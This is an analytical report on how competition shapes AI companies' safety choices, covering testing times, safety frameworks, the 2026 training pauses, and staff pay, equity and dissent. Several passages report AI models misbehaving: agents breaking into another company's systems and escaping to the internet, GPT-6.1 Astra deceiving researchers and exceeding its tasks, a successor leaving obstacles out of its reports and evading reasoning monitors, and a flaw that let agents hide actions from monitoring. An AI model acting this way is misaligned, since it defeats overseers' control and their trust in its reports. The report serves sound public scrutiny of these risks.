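Hospitals in England's National Health Service have competed under two different sets of rules. In the 1990s, the public bodies and family doctors who bought hospital care could bargain over its price. They could see how long patients waited for treatment, but nobody published hospitals' death rates. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times, but more of their heart attack patients died. Competition seems to have led hospitals to shorten waits by sacrificing aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

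From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering better or more convenient care. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared how death rates changed in places with several nearby hospitals and in places with few. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition, without higher spending. A nationwide improvement in medicine can't explain that difference, unless it reached the competitive areas sooner.

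Both studies used deaths from heart attacks. This measure is useful because ambulances generally take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so a competitive hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. The choice puzzled some critics, since someone having a heart attack doesn't shop around for a hospital. But the results make sense if hospitals that were trying to attract other patients became better run as a whole.

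### Where AI fits

Fixed prices can't explain why competition had different effects, because the government fixed prices for both the emissions tests and the later hospital reform. What customers wanted and could observe seems to matter more:

| Case | What the buyer wanted and could see | Who bore the hidden harm | Apparent effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | People breathing the air | More cheating |
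| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | Worse ratings, though disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care, at a fixed price | Patients | Fewer deaths |

Liability can help by making a company pay for harm that its customers don't see. But this only works if the company expects to get caught. In 2010, New York revoked or suspended the licences of 175 emissions-testing stations, about 1.5% of the total, and that evidently didn't stop the cheating.

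Liability also works less well for disasters larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. But if the company has only $5 billion to lose, the precaution would save it just $5 million on average, which is less than the precaution costs.

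AI products fit several rows of the table. Competition should reduce faults that customers notice, such as code that doesn't work, much as it improved hospital care after 2006. Refusals are more like emissions tests, because some customers want a model that will answer any question. A company that blocks dangerous requests may lose those customers to a less careful rival, while any resulting harm falls on other people. If developers can choose and pay the outside experts who test their models, those experts have the same incentive as rating agencies to give their clients good results.

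Safeguards against a rare catastrophe are the hardest case, because customers can't see whether they work and most of the victims would be outsiders. Regulators in the other industries could reinspect a car or count a hospital's deaths, but a safeguard against a disaster that has never happened has no such record to check.

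## Has competition changed the safety decisions of AI companies?

The evidence on whether competition has changed AI companies' safety decisions consists of individual cases. Economists could study the effects of competition on garages and hospitals because there were many of each, facing different amounts of competition. But there are only a few frontier labs, all of them have rivals, and they publish little about how they make safety decisions.

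To show that a rival caused a company's decision, we would need to know what the company had planned beforehand. Suppose a lab planned eight weeks of tests, heard that a competitor would launch in three weeks, and cut the tests to two weeks without learning anything new about the model's dangers or finding a faster way to test. Records of this would be convincing evidence that the competitor caused the cut, but labs don't publish such records.

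The available evidence is weaker. Companies sometimes cite competition as the reason for a safety decision, which deserves some weight but may be a convenient excuse. Employees sometimes tell reporters that their company hurried, but people who leak are often unhappy with their employer. In other cases, outsiders can only guess at a motive from when a decision was made. This is the weakest evidence, because labs release models so often that almost any decision falls close to a rival's launch.

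### Less time for testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* traces the story to three people who spoke to the Washington Post. They described pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders and said that invitations to a launch party went out before testing began. OpenAI's spokesman admitted that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

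These accounts are good evidence of a deadline, but they don't show why OpenAI's leaders chose it. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, so the leaders may have wanted to launch before Google did. That is only an inference from the timing, and companies without close rivals set deadlines too.

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT‑4o, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, nearly three months after launching the model. The tests may have been done before the launch, since OpenAI wrote that it evaluates new models before deploying them. But outsiders couldn't examine those tests until people had been using the model for months.

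In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once allowed months for safety testing, now gave testers days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

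The shorter tests are fairly well established by eight sources, but the reason for them is less clear. City AM links them to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, but the tester complained about how little time there was without giving a reason.

OpenAI had a different explanation. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the newspaper's story, a spokesperson pointed to a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came out four days after the story. In it, the company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve its models with less training than before. It could therefore release better models more often, and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional, slower expert studies to check their results.

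Companies could plausibly shorten safety testing for reasons other than competition. Computers can run in hours tests that once took people weeks, and a model that differs little from the last one may not need six months of study. According to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has since October 2024 allowed six months of improvements to a model before a full reassessment, instead of three, because it found that frequent testing left its staff too little time to test thoroughly.

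Some safety tests can't go much faster. OpenAI's list of deeper studies includes laboratory work on biological risks. Anthropic supported a large trial of that kind and found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Frequent releases can therefore weaken testing even if nobody deliberately shortens a test. Neither company has tried to measure how much of the pace comes from better technology and how much from fear of falling behind.

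### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company, if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, to relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and make its own safeguards less effective.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the competitor's release has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions.

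An invented example shows how the conditions could fail. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 10% chance of a terrible attack. Five other companies each add an independent 0.1% chance with strict safeguards, or 1% with looser ones. If all five are strict, the total risk is 10.4%. If one loosens its safeguards, the total rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which that company might not consider meaningful. If all five reason the same way, the total reaches 14.4%, although each is still far more careful than the first company.

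So far the clause shows only what OpenAI would be willing to do. OpenAI would have to announce any use of it, and does not appear to have announced any.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped a requirement from its own policy to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

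Anthropic's decision is the clearest case of a company naming competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. But the company was acting on a prediction. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so no particular rival had forced the decision.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, including a security standard that the research organisation RAND had described as not currently possible.

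Competition matters even to that last reason, because a company with no rivals could wait until an impossible safeguard became possible. It would still have to repay investors and pay for computing power, but it wouldn't have to worry about being overtaken while it waited.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up already had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They also note that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

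The change therefore mainly affects future models. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if its rivals were careless, but it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten in certain circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such a case and it can't match them. Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly predicted that the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be.

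Some loosened standards have no obvious connection to rivals. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it put that level of safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not call for protection against insiders. The timing suggests that the company may also have been fitting the standard to what it could achieve, which could happen without competition.

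### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 several companies slowed down. Security incidents came before OpenAI's pauses, including one in July in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. These are the main decisions at the two leading independent labs:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring |
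| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | To fix weaknesses after a model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; a successor came out on 17 November | It did not stay within its authorisation or report on its work well enough |
| Anthropic, reported in December | The first stage of training for new advanced models | Six weeks | A decision it said was independent of any security incidents |

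(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.)

Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and Meta delayed a Muse model because of what Mark Zuckerberg described as safety and security concerns.

OpenAI's August pause was partial. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, Fortune (2026) reported at the time. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later added that pausing had hurt it competitively and that it had not known whether other labs kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report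 that draws on TechCrunch.

The September pause ended after 11 days, when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training systems off from the internet.

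Outsiders can't easily judge whether 11 days was enough. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI dangers, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

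These decisions suggest that AI labs sometimes slow down even during a race. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and both companies held something back during it. Competition may still have affected how long the pauses lasted. Two pauses of 14 and 11 days took up about 7% of a year, and without rivals OpenAI might have paused for months or for the same length of time.

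OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to competitors. A break-in by its own agents could expose it to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents and alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim. If the case goes ahead, it could bring out internal plans and messages that would show what part competition played.

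### The model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting of these cases because OpenAI gave up a product, at least for a while. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had cancelled the model's October launch. According to Gangwar's summary of the report, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

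OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model didn't do as well as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Either description would worry both a safety researcher and a business that wanted to give the model access to its files, so we can't tell how much OpenAI acted out of concern for safety and how much it was withholding a product that customers would have disliked.

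OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before Anthropic listed its shares. That was two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled launch, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release the earlier model. Bloomberg mentions the timing but offers no evidence that OpenAI hurried because of the listing.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, in most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds close to one of OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.1 may have been much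 worse on both counts, but a fair comparison would need both models' scores.

### Has competition raised standards?

Competition could also improve safety if companies copy each other's precautions or compete for customers who want reliable products. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says it published its first safety framework in September 2023 partly to start one.

Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed it within a few months with broadly similar frameworks, and that some companies have since built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks.

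There is some written evidence of AI companies copying each other's safety practices. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that two of its new internal reports, one on a model's dangerous abilities and one on its safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had introduced its versions six months earlier. In another footnote, OpenAI credited Meta with helping to shape the criteria for which dangers to track.

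But companies can copy loopholes too. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI published a similar clause the following April. OpenAI didn't credit the idea to anyone, so only the timing suggests a connection. Even so, that possibility is a reason not to measure safety by the number of frameworks.

Governments are another possible cause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. California, New York and the European Union have since written similar duties into law. OpenAI now has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company that publishes a framework today may just be obeying the law, although Anthropic can fairly claim that early voluntary policies helped shape those laws.

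Customers' influence is easier to see in the products. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October 2026, it advertised that the model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and to admit what it couldn't do. On prompts designed to cause mistakes, the error rate at low effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). These figures are OpenAI's own, and they cover faults that a customer would notice, where the economic models predict that competition will help, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

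Independent ratings could make hidden precautions visible to customers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C, and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C−. The institute changed some of its questions in that time, which may partly explain the higher grades. In July no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from future AI. Even if safety practices did improve, that wouldn't show that companies were competing for good grades, since new laws and more dangerous models could also have led them to take more precautions.

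### Have published policies changed conduct?

Anthropic's own account is the best evidence that safety policies have changed what AI companies do. The company says its policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, because the policy required such safeguards before it could release certain models. It put the safeguards into effect in May 2025, when it still wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Most customers have no use for such filters, so without the policy Anthropic might have built them later or less well. But the company is judging its own success, and it cared about this danger before it wrote the policy.

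OpenAI's record is more mixed. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached this level, and it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. The threshold seems to have had some effect, although the July break-in had already given OpenAI good reason to be stricter.

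The rule stopped only some of the work on Astra. Eleven days later, some training and evaluation was continuing under tighter security, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Within two months it had released Terra, also at that level, to ordinary subscribers and developers. It charged developers half as much as it had for the previous Terra model.

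OpenAI may not have broken the rule, which only required it to specify adequate safeguards, and it says that Terra keeps the protections it built for Astra. But OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, and Help Net Security was still citing the 2025 version in late October.

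Frequent changes make it harder to check whether companies keep their commitments. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after the February rewrite, and again in July. OpenAI has changed how it rates models. In 2024 it gave each model a score that took safeguards into account, and only models that scored "medium" or below could go on sale. It now rates a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, and allows models with more dangerous abilities on sale if their safeguards are good enough. A model rated "Critical" in 2026 might have scored much lower under the earlier system, so the labels alone can't show whether OpenAI has become more or less strict.

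### What outsiders cannot see

Companies usually don't disclose how many hours they spend on testing. Reports of "one week" or "six months" don't show how much work was done, because they leave out the number of testers. Thirty people working a 40-hour week put in 1,200 hours, and so do five people over six weeks. The longer test may still be better, since some problems take time to appear. To find out whether competition shortens tests, researchers would need the hours spent on each model, the original testing schedule and the date of every change to it.

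Safety budgets are also unclear. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Monitoring would use another 2% of the company's total computing power if that activity used a tenth of it, and another 10% if it used half. OpenAI didn't say what share the activity uses, or how its spending on safety compares with its spending on making models more capable.

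The public finds out about cancelled releases and pauses only when someone reveals them. For example, it learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. Labs get no credit for quietly abandoning a dangerous model and no blame for quietly skipping a test. The known cases are therefore a poor sample, since most examples of haste come from leaks and most examples of restraint come from company announcements.

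Even people who work at an AI lab don't always know the details of its safety procedures. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that these details were closed off between teams, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

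## How do pay, hiring and departures affect safety inside companies?

Whatever a lab has promised, its employees run the safety tests, interpret the results and argue with managers about launch dates. Their beliefs about AI, and what they would lose by objecting or resigning, can therefore affect the lab's safety decisions.

### Who joins a lab

If the people most worried about AI won't work at a frontier lab, its staff will on average think AI is less dangerous than qualified people as a whole do, even if nobody changes their mind or keeps quiet for money. Suppose that qualified people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, with an average of 20%. If only those with estimates below 20% are willing to join, the average inside the lab is 10%. The staff will also meet few colleagues who disagree.

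Some people join for the opposite reason. They are worried about AI and want to work on making it safe, or they want careful people at the frontier. Adding some of those with estimates above 30% changes the average:

| Who joins | Average estimate inside the lab |
|---|---|
| Everyone below 20% | 10% |
| Everyone below 20% and one in five of those above 30% | 12.3% |
| Everyone below 20% and everyone above 30% | 18.3% |

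In the last row, the staff's average estimate is close to the pool's, but a third of them average 35% and the rest average 10%. If the worried third work in safety teams while the others set the launch dates, the company may behave much like the one in the first row.

Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic attracts people who take the danger seriously but distrust its rivals. As a group, they could still overrate how much more careful they are than everyone else.

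That is one former employee's impression. A survey could test it by asking lab staff and similar researchers elsewhere the same questions, but there seems to be no good published comparison. The best-known surveys of AI researchers sample people who have published conference papers, which mixes the two groups and misses engineers who don't publish. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove self-selection, because people may change their views after they join a lab. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they join.

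Labs could weaken the effect by hiring from other industries. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a former OpenAI safety employee wants Silicon Valley to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. These experts would have a lot to learn about AI, but they didn't choose their profession because of their views on AI.

### Pay for safety work

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures comparing pay for safety work with pay for making models more capable. The payroll records that Akcigit and colleagues studied do not separate the two, and job adverts usually leave out the size of the equity grant, which can be worth more than the salary. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on the risks of dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus equity, but we don't know what it pays someone equally senior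 who trains models.

A pay gap would also be hard to interpret, because people who care about safety may accept less money to work on it, as Stern's biologists did for scientific freedom. Lower pay therefore wouldn't prove that a lab values safety less. The gap between labs and non-profit research groups is probably larger, because non-profits have no equity to offer. A safety researcher who wants to be independent of the labs may have to give up the chance to get rich.

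### Equity and dissent

Unvested equity makes losing a job expensive. Suppose an engineer has $3 million of shares that will vest over the next three years. If objecting to a launch raises the engineer's chance of being fired by five percentage points, the objection costs the engineer $150,000 on average. If the share price triples, that rises to $450,000. Most objections probably carry no such risk, but employees can't always tell in advance which ones do.

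Researchers with scarce skills can often recover the equity they give up by quitting if they join a competitor that offers a new grant. Leaving the industry costs them much more. Equity may therefore lead unhappy staff to move to rival labs more often than it keeps them from resigning.

Shares that have already vested can discourage criticism too, because a scandal would lower their value. While a company is private, employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges or permits a sale, so they have a strong reason to avoid trouble shortly before a sale or a stock-market listing. After a listing, once any temporary ban on selling ends, they can sell their vested shares and may find it easier to resign.

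OpenAI plans to follow Anthropic onto the stock market in 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Anthropic's listing in November did not stop people from raising safety concerns. Days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. We can't tell from anonymous sources how common these fears are, or how many colleagues kept quiet because of their shares.

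General warnings about AI may now carry little risk for an employee. Anthropic itself listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks of its business in its prospectus for investors, Tom's Hardware reports. Telling the public about a specific test the company skipped would be riskier.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once gave departing employees a much more direct reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that it had asked them to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred signatories from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied some of the inputs to Gan's model.

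Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company promised not to do so, removed the clause against criticising it from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from that clause unless the promise was mutual. The press reported the following month that OpenAI would also let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses against criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

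These changes left other restrictions in place. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies not to ban criticism over risks and to support a culture of open debate. Even someone who is free to criticize a company may still be barred by a confidentiality agreement from revealing the evidence. OpenAI's promises date from 2024 and don't establish what its new recruits sign today.

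### Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon

When a safety researcher resigns, the company loses their knowledge of its models and of the weak points in its tests. The researcher may warn the public or join a competitor. Some people start a competitor, as Amodei and others did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

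Less than two weeks later, Leike joined Anthropic to work on the same problem, so his expertise left OpenAI but stayed in the field. Whether his move made AI safer overall depends on which company builds the more dangerous models and how much of the research Anthropic shares. It also showed OpenAI that its safety researchers could find work elsewhere, which gave the company a reason to treat the remaining ones better.

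Coxon's departure was different because he did not work on safety. He spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly", when he announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself, and said senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press.

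The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The two statements are compatible if he considers taking part in the race irresponsible in itself. On that reading, his resignation is evidence of what one insider feared, but doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a test or broke a promise.

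He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when asked about the OpenAI shares at Stanford in November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. Critics could fairly call him inconsistent, but his equity had not stopped him from speaking out. He had spent two months warning the public about a company whose success would have made him richer.

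According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), more than 100 million people saw the researcher's warning overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he already favoured regulation. Anthropic itself had lost one pretraining researcher, whom it could probably replace.

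Resignations can also make it easier for a company to ignore the next disagreement. In the invented lab where a third of the staff are worried, the average risk estimate is 18.3%. If half of the worried group resign in protest, the average falls to 15%, and the remaining critics have fewer allies. The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970 how an organisation loses the people most likely to press it to improve when those who care most about quality leave first.

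### A revolt and a petition

Employees who are hard to replace can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

In July 2026, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The two letters had little in common beyond their many signatures:

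| | OpenAI, November 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Over 90% of OpenAI's staff | 1,171 people at several companies by 29 July |
| Request | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI |
| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None |
| Position of top executives | Altman and several others wanted his return | Many signed, including Amodei |
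| What followed | Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which bound nobody |

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed that the board of the controlling non-profit couldn't dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, even though it was supposed to be able to overrule commercial interests. Employees had money at stake, since the company was arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion, but many may have signed the letter backing Altman out of loyalty or because they feared OpenAI would collapse. The board did not say it had dismissed him over safety, though people sometimes describe the revolt as a defeat for safety.

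Managers largely agreed with the 2026 letter, so it did not test whether employees could overrule them. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also did not call for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this allowed people to sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, who complained that the letter still understated the danger.

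Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on 28 July by its number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures fit Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff take the risks more seriously, but they may also reflect who organised the petition and whose chief executive signed it, and many who didn't sign may never have seen it.

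Nearly a quarter of the people who did sign withheld their names. A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 are anonymous, even though the letter was mild and the head of Anthropic had signed it. The anonymous signatories may have feared their employers, or just unwelcome attention online. Coxon signed under his own name, six weeks before he resigned.

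Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed the letter in August, when it had more than 1,300 signatures (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, proposed in November that AI companies agree to limit how capable their models become until researchers can better understand and monitor them. He might have proposed this without the letter.

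Letters signed by staff at more than one company can also show employees what people at rival firms would support. When hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff called for limits on military AI, they accused US officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. That strategy, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). Similarly, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are more willing to stop when they trust each other to do the same.

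A real test of employees' power over safety would be a large group of researchers refusing to work on a model until their company met a stated condition. That would be harder to organise than the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, because saving the company protected employees' shares, whereas delaying a model could reduce their value. A rival might also hire the researchers who refused, or release its own model first.

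### Should safety-minded people work at frontier labs?

One argument for joining an AI company is that employees can study models before release. Outsiders can study only released models, but many of the worst problems appear earlier. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders will see even less if labs keep their strongest systems for internal use, as some employees propose. Insiders can test these systems, object to a launch and recognise misleading public statements. If everyone who is worried about safety stays away, the decisions will be left to people who are less worried.

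Opponents answer that access is of little use without authority. A respected safety team can make a lab look responsible and help it recruit, even if managers ignore the team's advice. The team's research may also make products more reliable, which helps fund the next, more powerful model. Recruits come to depend on the company's equity, and independent groups lose people who could have checked the lab's claims. Coxon argued in his resignation posts that entering the race to build superintelligence is an arrogant gamble that no private company has the right to take.

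How much a recruit improves safety by taking a job at an AI company depends largely on who would get it otherwise. If the next candidate would do nearly the same safety research, the recruit adds little and might do more good at a non-profit that can't fill its posts. But if the next candidate would be much less willing to object to a dangerous launch, taking the job could matter a great deal, even if both are equally good researchers.

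Someone who joins an AI company to train more capable models speeds up the race directly, so they need a stronger reason to join than someone who will test the models. Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact if he had stayed at Anthropic to do safety research, and he left open the possibility of going back.

Anyone considering such a job has good reason to ask whether the safety team can delay a launch or publish an unwelcome result, and whether it has ever done so. A promise of resources is not enough, since Leike's team had one and still struggled to get computing power.

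## What could moderate the rush and its effects?

Someone who asks a lab such questions may find a better employer, but the answers won't change what the lab gains by finishing ahead of its rivals. Broader measures are meant to shrink that gain, limit how many companies compete for it, slow them all down or make careless work harder to hide. Governments and companies have tried few of these in AI, so the evidence comes mostly from economic models and other industries.

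### Shrinking the prize

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The promise would cover profits above a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1%, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. No company has ever earned close to that, so the promise costs little to make today.

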